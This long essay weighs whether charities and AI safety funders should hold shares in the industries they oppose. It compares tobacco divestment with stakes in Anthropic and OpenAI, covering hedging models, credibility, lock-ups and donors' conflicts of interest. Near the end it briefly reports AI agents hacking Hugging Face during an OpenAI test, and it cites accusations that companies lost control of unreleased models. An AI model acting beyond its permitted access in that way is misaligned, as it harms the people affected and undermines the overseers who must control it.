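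These assumptions are very favorable to hedging. If a campaign persuades a fixed fraction of smokers to quit, its value triples only if the number of smokers triples. If there are instead 10 percent more smokers than expected in a boom and 10 percent fewer in a slump, the extra return falls to 3 points even with a perfect correlation, and to 0.9 points with a correlation of 0.3. A loss of credibility of less than 1 percent would cancel the smaller return.

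Hillebrandt's own figures, which concern climate change, also depend on money doing much more good in one future than in another. A $1 million endowment earns $50,000 if the owner diversifies normally. If the owner buys fossil fuel shares, it earns $10,000 in a future with mild warming and $60,000 in one with severe warming. The figures assume that money does ten times as much good in the severe case, so the fossil fuel shares do about 11 percent more good overall, even though they earn $15,000 less on average. If money did less than four times as much good in the severe case, the diversified portfolio would do more good.

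### Dickens's test of hedging against AI progress

In 2022 Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for donors, tried to estimate whether mission hedging would work for people who fund AI safety. These funders worry that AI will advance faster than safety research, so their hedge would be a basket of shares that rise when AI advances quickly.

Dickens models donors who have half their money in a diversified portfolio and half in a single company, which they want to sell gradually. The model calculates whether they would do more good by moving the next dollar from the single company to the AI basket or to the diversified portfolio. In the main version, the value of a dollar spent on safety rises in proportion to AI progress. Dickens compares research to drawing ideas from an urn. If advanced AI arrives soon, researchers get fewer draws, so each extra one matters more.

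The model also assumes that AI shares return 7 percent a year, the same as other American shares. Donors who expect AI shares to beat the market already have a financial reason to buy them, and Dickens wanted to know whether hedging alone was a good enough reason.

The answer depends heavily on how unpredictable AI progress is and how closely share prices follow it. Dickens estimated the unpredictability from the revenues of other industries, scores on AI tests and forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, and got figures ranging from 4 to 20 percent a year. The test scores had a correlation of only 0.17 with an index of semiconductor companies, barely higher than the 0.15 for the American stock market. Dickens thought a carefully chosen basket of shares could have a higher correlation, but probably not above 0.5.

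Hedging usually did worse than the alternatives. The AI basket beat a portfolio of the world's shares and bonds if AI progress varied by 20 percent a year and the correlation was at least 0.25. If progress varied by 10 percent, the correlation had to be 0.5, and below 10 percent the basket did worse at any plausible correlation. Dickens preferred a portfolio that favors types of shares that have done well in the past, such as cheap ones, and it beat the AI basket even on optimistic assumptions about hedging.

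The main reason is that donors can borrow to buy more of a diversified portfolio. It is much steadier than a basket of AI shares, so they can do this without taking more risk than they would with shares in one large company. Dickens expected the world portfolio to return 5 percent a year, or 12 percent if donors borrowed up to that level of risk. A hedge has to make up for the return that donors give up by not investing this way.

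The case for mission hedging is also weaker than the case for hedging by businesses. Dickens gives the example of a bakery with a 10 percent profit margin whose only cost is wheat. If the price of wheat rises by 5 percent, the bakery loses about half its profit, so it has a strong reason to hedge. If AI progress is 5 percent faster than expected, a dollar spent on safety becomes only slightly more valuable.

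Dickens was only 70 percent confident that AI safety donors shouldn't move money into a hedge, and the result doesn't transfer easily to an ordinary charity, because few charities would borrow several times their endowment to invest. Dickens thought that donors who can't borrow should probably hedge, although an earlier and more general version of the model had mostly given the opposite result. The share price data also end in 2021, when AI was a small part of the business of companies such as Google, so the correlation may well be higher now.

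*When to diversify?* used Dickens's research but was more favorable to hedging. It suggested that a donor concerned only with AI risk might plausibly keep 20 percent of a portfolio in AI shares. Both analyses allow for some hedging, but neither supports putting most of a donor's money into it.

### Whether the shares rise when the money is needed

Tobacco's history shows how hard it is to find a good hedge. A charity that owned tobacco shares as a hedge against smoking between 2002 and 2016 would have made a lot of money while smoking declined.

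A supporter of hedging could reply that the companies' performance should be compared with what people expected. In 2000 investors feared that lawsuits would ruin the industry. Had that happened, anti-smoking charities would have had less to do. The companies survived, and a charity that had bought their shares that year would have had much more money to spend against them. This is probably the best example of how mission hedging might have worked, though nobody knows how much the companies' survival increased the good each pound did.

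For a charity that lobbies, the correlation could easily go the wrong way. Tobacco shares are likely to fall when a government seriously considers a large tax increase. That may also be when a campaign can achieve the most, because a little more pressure might get the tax passed. The charity would then have the least money when spending it would do the most good, as in the bottom row of the table.

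Commenters on Hillebrandt's essay raised similar doubts about AI. A scandal might lower AI companies' share prices and also be a sign of worse problems to come, so safety donors would lose money just as their work became more urgent. Hillebrandt answered that donors could spread their money over many AI companies, and that scandals have little effect on share prices unless they show that the technology is less capable than investors thought. Owning many companies helps if one of them has a scandal, but not if governments respond by restricting them all.

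Roth Tran suggests that an anti-tobacco foundation could avoid owning cigarette companies by investing in a related business, such as a maker of medical devices for smoking-related illness. This would be less embarrassing but probably a weaker hedge. Hillebrandt points out that medical device companies can do well while people's health improves and badly while it worsens.

### Whether the money comes in time

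A hedge is useful only if the charity can still spend the profits on something that works. Hillebrandt admits that fossil fuel shares might keep rising until it is too late to do much about climate change, and says that hedging against AI might work best if the technology develops slowly.

*Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, an essay addressed to people who own shares in leading AI companies, makes this objection. If those shares rise sharply, advanced AI is probably close, and there will be little time to hire researchers or build relationships with politicians. A grant made now can help an organization grow so that it can use more money later. Opponents of regulation also own AI shares, so they will have more to spend on lobbying if the shares rise sharply.

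Other donors may own the same shares. If the shares rose, these donors would all have more money at once and compete to fund the same projects, so each extra dollar would do less good. *When to diversify?* counts this as a negative return and argues that it matters more to most effective altruists than any benefit from hedging. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* accepts hedging as a reason to keep some money in AI companies, but argues that safety donors as a group probably own too much.

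The objection about timing is much stronger for AI than for tobacco. Smoking usually takes decades to cause lung cancer, so if cigarette sales rise this year, a charity can still prevent many of the deaths by helping people quit over the next ten years. Other anti-smoking charities are also unlikely to have become rich from tobacco shares, since so few would own them.

### Whether people would still trust the charity

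The damage to trust is a bigger problem for health charities. The experiments on disclosed interests don't show how much credibility a charity would lose by owning tobacco shares, so nobody can say whether 12 percent is too high or too low. But a small hedge is hardly worth any risk, because putting £1 of the example charity's £100 into tobacco would raise its expected good only from 220 units to 220.3.

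The charity has to own a lot of tobacco shares to gain much, and owning so many gives people a better reason to distrust it. A charity with 30 percent of its endowment in tobacco would lose 3 percent of the endowment if a new tax cut the share price by 10 percent. Roth Tran says in a footnote that staff might fight an industry less hard if they knew that the endowment paying their salaries depended on it. The charity could tell its supporters that it needs less money if smoking falls, but its employees would still need their jobs.

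Roth Tran argues that a foundation worried about its reputation can explain that its investment is strategic and doesn't mean that it supports the company. Another of Roth Tran's answers is that most American foundations have no donors to lose, since 64 percent of them received no donations in 2011. That helps a foundation funded by a rich family's gift, but not Cancer Research UK, which gets most of its income from the public. Even a foundation without donors needs officials and patients to believe what it says about smoking.

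She also proposes using financial contracts, such as options, whose value follows the share price without making the foundation a shareholder. This difference might matter legally, but it probably wouldn't protect the foundation from bad press. The foundation would still make money when cigarette companies did well, and the headline "cancer charity bets on cigarettes" is at least as bad as "cancer charity owns tobacco shares".

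Disclosing the strategy would at least prevent accusations of secrecy, and Roth Tran sees a possible financial advantage in it. If investors knew that a foundation would spend its tobacco profits on helping people quit, they should pay less for the shares, so the foundation could announce its plan first and then buy cheaply. Hillebrandt goes further and imagines a group of investors who publicly promise to use their profits against the market leader. But the share price would fall only if the planned campaigns were large enough to threaten a company like Philip Morris, and few charities could afford campaigns of that size.

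Openness doesn't resolve the complicity argument, which holds that profiting from smoking is wrong whatever the charity does with the money. Roth Tran relies here on a 1987 article by William Irvine, who rejected the principle that it is always wrong to benefit from other people's wrongdoing. Irvine thought the wrong lay in enabling wrongdoers, and that an investor can't excuse a purchase as too small to matter, because it might do harm if everyone made it. Roth Tran replies that even if all the foundations fighting an industry bought its shares, they would probably still be too small to help it. That is plausible for tobacco, since even very large investors have little effect on those companies' cost of capital. Someone who accepts the complicity argument will still object to the profit, though spending tobacco dividends on helping smokers quit is surely less bad than spending them on lower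 tuition, as Rice University's president said the university did.

English law would make this strategy difficult for a cancer charity. On a strict reading of *Harries*, its trustees should not own tobacco shares. Under *Butler-Sloss*, they could argue that the shares further the charity's purposes by funding more of its work when smoking increases. But they would need good evidence, and a court might reasonably ask why they had ignored how donors were likely to react.

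### Whether any health charity has tried it

No health charity seems to have adopted mission hedging. Roth Tran wrote in 2017 that foundations "have not been implementing this strategy", and neither she nor Hillebrandt names a foundation that had used it. The American Medical Association and the British Heart Foundation both said they had little control over the tobacco shares in their retirement funds. If either had wanted the shares as a hedge, it would have had good reason to say so.

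The closest thing to this proposal in the tobacco disputes was Philip Morris's suggestion that Yale and Johns Hopkins spend their tobacco profits on research. But research coordinated with the industry would hardly have been a way to fight smoking, and there is no sign that either university took up the idea.

Large health charities have generally avoided tobacco shares instead. Civil Society's *Nearly a third of largest charity investors provide no ethical policy* reports that nine big British charities exclude tobacco from their investments.

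The anti-smoking charity Action on Smoking and Health (ASH) deliberately owns tobacco shares. It keeps a nominal holding in BAT so that its staff can attend the company's annual meeting and question the board, according to *Insights from British American Tobacco's AGM* (Duffy, 2026). In 2025 its representatives sat with University of Bath researchers who had got in by borrowing a shareholder's vote, according to *BAT answers questions on lobbying, tax and health warnings at its AGM* (Chamberlain, 2025). ASH's holding lets it question the board but is far too small to pay for a campaign if cigarette sales go up.

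## AI safety funders and organizations with a stake in AI companies

AI safety funders own far more stock in AI companies than health charities ever seem to have owned in tobacco companies. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the field's largest donors, were among the first investors in Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away shares worth about $112 billion, and some of that money will probably reach safety groups. The charity behind OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a stake worth even more. It is harder to find out whether the research and advocacy groups that depend on such donors own AI shares themselves.

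### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 each on November 18, 2026, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. They opened at $111.50 but had fallen to about $88 by the close of the second day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). News reports disagree about the company's total value. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) gives $1.5 trillion, while *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives about $1.1 trillion. The higher figure presumably includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as staff stock options.

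Anthropic shares give outsiders little formal power. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026), a special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the company and Google owns 13.4 percent, but their Class N shares carry no vote on general matters. A safety donor who kept voting shares to oppose the founders would lose every general vote on which the founders voted together. Talking to managers might achieve more, and Moskovitz was once a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board.

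### What the founders and staff have pledged

Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion. All have pledged 80 percent of their stock to philanthropic causes, but the pledges are not legally binding, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Each founder also sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, or 1.4 percent of their holdings.

Anthropic has about 5,300 employees and matches the shares they give to charity. About half of them take part, according to a company announcement quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). An employee who has helped colleagues plan their giving said that Anthropic adds three shares for each one that relatively early employees give, on up to half of their equity. Later employees get a one-to-one match on up to a quarter of theirs. An early employee who gives $1 million of stock can therefore bring charities $4 million.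 One employee reported having made a legally binding pledge of half their shares, which is a firmer commitment than the founders' promises.

In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic also committed 5 percent of its stock to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval. That stock would be worth about $55 billion at the offer price. The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. However, Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so the fund is not an independent charity.

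Anthropic says a total of roughly 20 percent of its shares will go to the public good. The founders' pledges make up about 10 percent of the shares now outstanding, and the fund makes up another 5 percent. That leaves about 5 percent for staff donations and the company's match, if the 20 percent figure is also based on shares now outstanding.

Much of this money will go to causes other than AI safety. Charities that work on poverty and animal welfare are preparing for it too, and Anthropic's main example of what its fund might do is help workers who lose out because of AI. But even a small fraction would be large for the safety field, since one percent of the founders' pledges is more than $1 billion.

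### Tallinn, Moskovitz and the unnamed nonprofit

Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in May 2021, which raised $124 million. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested. Tallinn invested again in the next round, in 2022. It is unclear how much of Anthropic he still owns. His policy is to invest in AI and eventually spend the proceeds on safety grants.

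In early 2025, Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from selling them. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of the New York Times report on the transfer. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Moskovitz told the newspaper that they had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down.

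Transferring the funder's stake to a nonprofit addresses the complaint that a safety donor is getting rich from AI. The conflict remains, though, because the nonprofit now has more to spend if Anthropic prospers. If the nonprofit pays for AI safety work, its stake conflicts with its mission at least as awkwardly as the holdings in the tobacco cases did, and the stake is much larger.

Keeping the nonprofit's name secret also invites guesses. In a hostile social media post in September, Bass (2026) claimed that the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, held more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, and that this was most of its portfolio. The figure is unconfirmed. Bass also claimed that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI models, could not judge Anthropic fairly because organizations that fund it depend on the stock. Such an indirect link is not evidence that METR has softened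 any finding, but the unnamed nonprofit could answer at least part of the accusation by publishing what it owns and whom it pays.

Good Ventures gives much of its money on the advice of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014. If Bass's figure is right, the Anthropic shares alone are worth nearly that much.

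### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation began as the nonprofit that created OpenAI, and it received a large stake when the company reorganized in October 2025. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, which showed that it held about $140.2 billion of equity in the company and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares at the end of 2025. The equity was about 26 percent of OpenAI. Investors have valued the company more highly since then. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 for a stock market listing at a valuation of $852 billion.

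The OpenAI Foundation funds disease research and efforts to reduce the harms of AI, so it overlaps with the AI safety field but is not a typical member of it. The closest parallel in the tobacco disputes was the Kellogg Foundation, which had more than half of its assets in a food company, but the OpenAI Foundation's assets are far more concentrated. If a new safety law cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the foundation would lose nearly $17 billion, about 400 times the $41 million it gave away in 2025. Anyone running the foundation would find that potential loss hard to ignore when deciding whether to fund a campaign for the law.

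### Whether safety organizations own AI shares themselves

At least one nonprofit in the field has bought AI shares directly. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, which funds work on the long-term risks of new technologies, took part in Anthropic's 2021 and 2022 funding rounds, according to the company's announcements. It is unclear whether the center still owns the shares.

Less information is available about the investments of groups that do research, evaluate models or lobby governments. They may have little money to invest, since many spend their grants within a few years. A group with savings in a broad index fund probably owns a little of Amazon and Google, and through them a very small stake in Anthropic. Now that Anthropic is public, such funds can also buy its shares directly. Comic Relief similarly held its tobacco shares through pooled funds.

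AI safety groups' dependence on donors who own AI shares is probably a bigger problem than any shares the groups own themselves. Suppose a safety group has a budget of $10 million and gets 40 percent of it from Anthropic's staff. If Anthropic's share price halved and those gifts halved with it, the group would lose $2 million a year. A cancer charity with 1 percent of its endowment in tobacco had much less reason to worry about the price of cigarette shares. The safety group would have this problem even if it owned no shares and immediately sold any that donors gave it.

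Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. METR has also turned down donations in order to be impartial and to look it. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. The safety nonprofits Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had published no policy on gifts from the companies' employees. Transformer also has a stake in the subject because its main funder is Coefficient Giving, as the article discloses.

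In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a policy that calls for independent bodies to review its safety claims and requires that they have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. A reviewer that owned no Anthropic shares could therefore meet the policy's wording but still depend on the share price through its donors.

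Critics think the money may already affect which groups get funded. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which wants to halt development of more powerful AI. She has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organization because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Funders can also refuse for many other reasons, including doubts about a group's methods. But one writer on the effective altruists' forum predicted that donors from the industry would avoid funding its opponents, and warned that people could easily portray groups that take the money as "something like a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders".

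### Why these shares are harder to sell

An early investor in a private company pays the company itself, while a charity that buys tobacco shares on the stock exchange pays the previous owner. Tallinn's and Moskovitz's money helped Anthropic get started when it had few other resources. By November 2026 the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its public offering and a simultaneous private sale, more than 900 times what it raised in its first funding round. Selling the shares now would not undo any harm their investment did by speeding up AI, or any good it did by giving a more cautious company a chance. The effect argument therefore matters much more for deciding whether to invest in a new AI company than for deciding whether to sell the shares later.

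Anthropic employees receive shares as pay. If an employee refuses them, the company's other owners, including Amazon and Google, keep a slightly larger share of it. Accepting the shares and donating them moves the same wealth to a charity, and Anthropic may match the donation. Doctors deciding whether to buy tobacco stock did not face this tradeoff, because refusing to buy it took nothing away from any charity.

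Health bodies such as the AMA could also sell their tobacco shares quickly once they decided to. Shares in a private company are harder to sell because they have no public market and the company usually has to approve a sale. Before Anthropic's listing, its employees depended on occasional offers to buy their stock, such as one in February 2026 that let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion.

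Going public loosens these limits only gradually. Under a lock-up, existing owners agree not to sell for a set time after the listing. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reports that staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day. MarketWatch found the rest of the timetable in Anthropic's prospectus:

| Date | Shares that owners become free to sell |
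|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | up to 315 million |
| December 15, 2026 | up to 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million |
| January 19, 2027 | 353 million |
| February 2, 2027 | 353 million |
| Shortly after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

Other shares come out of lock-up over the next year. According to Pollard, many employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock before the spring. The lock-ups cover about 15.5 billion shares, including some that Anthropic has not yet issued, so they almost certainly apply to the early investors too. A safety donor who still owned Anthropic shares in December 2026 may just not have been allowed to sell them yet.

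But Transformer reported that buyers were struggling to find willing sellers among Anthropic's staff, many of whom thought the company was worth more than its price. One employee believed that colleagues who had sold shares earlier had mostly used the money to exercise more stock options, so that they could give more later. Holding shares proved profitable. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, about a third of its value after the listing, though the company had issued more shares in the meantime.

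American tax law also favors waiting until a charity can take the shares. A donor who sells stock that has risen a lot normally owes tax on the gain, but if the donor gives the stock to a charity and the charity sells it, neither usually pays that tax. Donors who plan to give away the proceeds therefore have good reason to give the shares instead, which leaves charities to decide when to sell.

### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for taking equity

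In late 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He thinks the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thinks Anthropic should perhaps, at some point, drop out of the AI race on its own. He accepted Anthropic shares even though dropping out could wipe out much of their value.

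Carlsmith accepts that equity creates a conflict of interest. An employee with equity who chooses safety over commercial success loses money, perhaps a lot, and he doesn't want that to affect his decisions. But he said he doesn't turn down so much money "casually". He could give some of it away, and he also wanted security, freedom in his later career, money for his own projects and help for his family. He plans to keep reviewing the decision, and to give up the equity if his role or his view of the risks changes.

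One critic replied that someone who helps evaluate an AI system should, as a basic precaution, not stand to lose a fortune if the system turns out to be unsafe. The critic argued that people rationalize, and that the evidence about AI risk is so ambiguous that even an honorable person could do so without noticing. Another Anthropic employee answered that the equity had almost no effect on their decisions, and thought that their friends, their colleagues and a secure, prestigious job biased them far more. A third person pointed out that not noticing a bias is poor evidence of not having one.

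The employee is probably right that shares are only one source of bias, and Carlsmith would depend on Anthropic for his salary even if he refused shares. But the other sources of bias are a weak reason to keep shares, because shares are much easier to give up than friends, and someone who already has several reasons to think well of a company should be wary of adding another.

Pledging shares to charity reduces an employee's conflict of interest less than it seems to. Suppose an early Anthropic employee has $4 million of stock, and delaying a new model would cut the share price by 10 percent. Without a pledge, the delay would cost the employee $400,000. If the employee had given away half of the stock and Anthropic had added three shares for each share donated, charities would own $8 million of stock. The delay would then cost the employee $200,000 and the charities $800,000. This is an improvement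 if the concern is greed, but an employee who chose the charities because they save lives might find their loss harder to accept than a personal one.

Carlsmith also considered what the general rule should be. AI companies could pay all their staff, or only their safety staff, in cash instead of equity. If companies kept offering equity and safety staff were expected to refuse it, those staff would have to take a large pay cut, and some good researchers would choose other work. Paying safety staff the same total in cash avoids this problem and seems the best of these options, but the companies would have to adopt it, because an individual employee can only take or refuse the shares.

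The discussion also produced a new version of the argument that people are more convincing when they speak against their own interests. An Anthropic employee with equity who asks for an expensive delay can tell colleagues that they would all lose money, which might well persuade them because they know what a delay would cost. This works badly outside the company, where many people believe that AI companies warn about extinction to make their products sound powerful, and may mistake a shareholder's sincere warning for advertising. The critics therefore cared most about the employees whose judgment outsiders might one day have to trust.

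### The argument over investing and selling

An advantage of Tallinn's policy is its definite purpose. If he had refused to invest, other people might have owned the shares and spent the profits on something else. His money grows with the industry, which also gives him a modest hedge. The policy is weaker where an investor's money makes a real difference to what an AI company can do, because his grants then have to make up for any harm the company does with that money. Investments were more likely to make such a difference in 2021 than they are today. The policy also works only if he can sell his shares in time for the grants to be useful.

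At least one investor took the opposite view and declined Anthropic shares. Buying them would have signaled approval of the company, and owning them might have biased the investor's judgment. Both are good reasons for someone who expects to advise the public or governments about AI. But $100,000 invested in March 2025, when Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion, would probably have grown to more than $1 million by the listing, even allowing for the new shares issued since. The investor gave up money that could have paid for safety research to keep their independence, which is much harder to value.

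Some writers on the Effective Altruism Forum compare safety donors who own AI shares to climate donors who own oil companies. The comparison explains why outsiders find the shares suspicious even without evidence that anyone is biased. Moskovitz might reply that he invested to make AI safer, whereas few climate donors buy oil shares to make oil cleaner. That defends his original purchase better than it defends keeping the shares now, since he says that Anthropic is moving too fast. Outsiders also have to take this defense on trust.

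Other forum writers think selling would achieve too little to matter. They are right that the direct effect on Anthropic would be small. Investors traded 857 million Anthropic shares on the first day. If the nonprofit's stake is worth $7.7 billion, selling all of it at $88 a share would have added about 87 million shares, or a tenth of that day's trading. One seller of this size could hardly keep the share price down for long. A lower price would hurt Anthropic if it had to raise money again, which it may have to do because it has about $900 billion of long-term spending commitments.

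The sale would matter much more to the seller. It would end the nonprofit's financial interest in Anthropic's success and turn shares that could lose half their value in a bad year into money it could commit to grants. If the shares kept rising, as they did for the employees who waited to sell, the nonprofit would have made more by holding them, though the gains might come too late to spend well.

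## How far AI companies resemble tobacco companies

AI companies differ from tobacco companies in several ways that make owning their shares easier for a charity to defend, especially if it wants to reform the companies rather than close them. But some safety donors have far more of their wealth in AI than health charities ever had in tobacco. Safety groups also have to keep judging individual AI companies, whereas a cancer charity could oppose every cigarette maker without studying any of them.

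The table compares the two industries on six points. The last column shows how strong the case for selling AI shares is on each point, compared with the case for selling tobacco shares.

| | Tobacco companies | AI companies | Case for selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of the product | Very few | Many | Weaker |
| Agreement about the harm | Strong, and ordinary use causes it | Weak, and the worst harm may come from future systems | Weaker on complicity, stronger on credibility |
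| What critics want | An end to cigarettes | Regulation, a pause or a ban | Weaker for reformers |
| Companies' help with the critics' work | Little, and often misleading | Some | Weaker |
| Shareholders' influence | Little | Little | About the same |
| Size of the stake | Often 1 to 3 percent of the owner's funds | Sometimes most of them | Stronger |

### Benefits and harms

Derek Bok sold Harvard's tobacco shares partly because cigarettes did almost no good. Few people would say that about AI. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which wants governments to keep AI companies out of their markets if the companies can't meet basic safety requirements. But he wrote in *Statement* (2026) that AI tools people can control could drive scientific discovery and cure diseases. The complicity argument is weaker when much of the profit comes from helping people.

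Public health professionals support divestment from some harmful industries more than others. *Can public health reconcile profits and pandemics?* (Collin, Hill and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 335 public health researchers, advocates and policymakers. More than three-quarters strongly agreed that health charities and public bodies should sell all their tobacco investments. About two-thirds said the same of alcohol, and fewer than 40 percent did so for makers of highly processed food. Respondents who found the food questions difficult often said that food is a necessity and that the industry makes both good and bad products. The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts, so the percentages may not hold for the whole profession. Still, support for divesting from AI companies would probably be closer to the level for food than for tobacco.

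There is also less agreement about the harm from AI than about the harm from tobacco. By 1981, when the AMA's delegates debated their tobacco shares, doctors had decades of evidence that cigarettes kill people who smoke them in the normal way. The catastrophe that AI safety groups fear most has not happened, experts disagree about how likely it is, and an ordinary use such as asking a chatbot to draft a letter won't cause it. There have been smaller incidents. In the summer of 2026, for example, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but this happened during a test that OpenAI was running, not in ordinary use.

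Ordinary use of AI contributes to the danger because the income from it helps pay for more powerful systems. AI shareholders have a reason to prevent a catastrophe, because it could ruin the company, while a tobacco company can prosper for decades as its customers die. But this reason may not be strong enough. Suppose delaying a model would cost a company 5 percent of its value, and releasing it on time carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster that makes the shares worthless. The shareholders lose 5 percent by waiting and an average of 1 percent by releasing it on time, so they should prefer to release it. A safety charity that counts the harm to everybody else would want the delay.

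Uncertainty about the harm weakens the complicity argument, since a trustee who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely has less reason to feel guilty about the profits. But it strengthens the credibility argument. A cancer charity with tobacco shares could never have convinced doctors that cigarettes were safe. By contrast, few outsiders can check a safety group's conclusion that a new AI model is safe enough to release, so most have to trust the group's judgment.

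### Who wants regulation and who wants a ban

Tobacco campaigners mostly wanted people to stop smoking, and some asked the companies to leave the business. AI safety groups disagree among themselves about what should happen to AI companies.

On September 16, 2026, 20 organizations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate asking for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits of AI models, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws. Companies could continue developing AI under these rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), an advocacy group, published the letter. The signatories included FLI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, FAR.AI and the Secure AI Project.

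The signatories describe the letter's demands as a minimum, so some of them may want much more. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) signed as an individual. Two of MIRI's leaders had argued for a worldwide halt in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

FLI's position is between regulation and a ban. Eight days after the letter, Aguirre called for requiring companies to get a license before developing a system and another before releasing it, and for executives to face criminal charges if their systems cause significant harm. He also wanted a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. In October 2025, FLI had organized a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until the public wants it and scientists broadly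 agree that it is safe.

Others prioritize halting the development of advanced AI. Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urges governments to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning. More than 60 organizations and experts have called for a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Holly Elmore's PauseAI US also supports a halt.

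These groups often work together. FLI, ControlAI and Pause AI all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping humans in charge of AI, alongside trade unions and religious organizations. *Mapping the movement for climate change and health in England* (Issa, Baker and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar mixture among health groups that campaign on climate change. "Insiders" lobby officials for gradual change, while "outsiders" protest and demand more radical change, which can make the insiders' requests look moderate. The paper suggests that a movement can benefit from having both kinds of group, though most of its authors worked in the movement they describe. If they are right, a movement doesn't need all its groups to adopt the same policy on shares.

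A group that wants a worldwide ban on building much more powerful AI has the same problem with AI shares as a cancer charity has with tobacco shares. Anthropic's market value presumably depends on investors expecting it to sell such systems, so the group would probably lose most of its investment in Anthropic if it succeeded. Compulsory audits would cost Anthropic much less than a ban, and might even help it if smaller competitors struggled to pay for them.

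### Why a reformer might keep the shares

Some reformers believe that somebody will build powerful AI regardless of what the reformers do, and that a careful company should be the one to build it. They want that company to attract good researchers, win customers from its more reckless competitors and have a say in new laws. If its shares rise because it is doing these things, the reformers' plan is working. A rise in Philip Morris's shares could not be a sign of success for a cancer charity, because the company made more money when people smoked more.

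On this view, the shares don't conflict with the group's mission, just as a heart charity's stake in a company that makes blood pressure drugs doesn't conflict with the charity's. The charge of hypocrisy also fails, because the group has never said that the company should not exist. Selling the shares might even mislead people into thinking the group advises everyone against investing in the company.

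AI companies also do some of the reformers' work, such as research on how to control AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI firms to slow the development of powerful systems, according to Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026). Later that month, he and Sam Altman of OpenAI were among the executives who asked the United Nations Security Council for common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. A tobacco executive in 1981 would have been unlikely to ask the industry to sell fewer cigarettes. The letter that ARI published accepts that the companies' voluntary agreements have brought some progress, but accuses them of not being fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

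However, someone can want a company to survive without wanting its shares to rise. Anthropic could lose half its value and still be one of the largest companies in the world. If reformers won strict rules that made AI much more expensive to develop, Anthropic might survive while its shareholders lost hundreds of billions of dollars. Reformers and shareholders agree that the company should exist, but they may well disagree about how it should behave, which is the subject of most of a reformer's work.

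Owning shares can also influence whether someone favors reform or a ban. A donor with billions of dollars in Anthropic has a financial reason to prefer reform before looking at any evidence. Dustin Moskovitz says he invested to promote safety, so he may well have favored reform before he owned the shares. But if he later came to think that only a ban would work, saying so would risk lowering the value of the shares that he and his wife gave to a nonprofit.

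### Why a reformer's shares may be a worse conflict

A cancer charity had to judge cigarettes only once, but an AI safety organization must repeatedly judge whether a new model is safe to release, whether a company has kept its promises and whether the law it supports is too weak. Owning shares in the company can tempt the organization to give convenient answers to these questions, which other people need it to answer honestly.

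A nonprofit that evaluates AI models might have $20 million of its $50 million endowment in one AI company. If it tested the company's latest model and concluded that the release should wait, and its report cut the share price by 10 percent, the nonprofit would lose $2 million. It may have to write several such reports a year. A cancer charity of the same size with 1 percent of its endowment in tobacco would lose only $50,000 from the same fall. The charity also could not protect its shares by changing its view of cigarettes, because nobody relied on it to determine whether they were dangerous.

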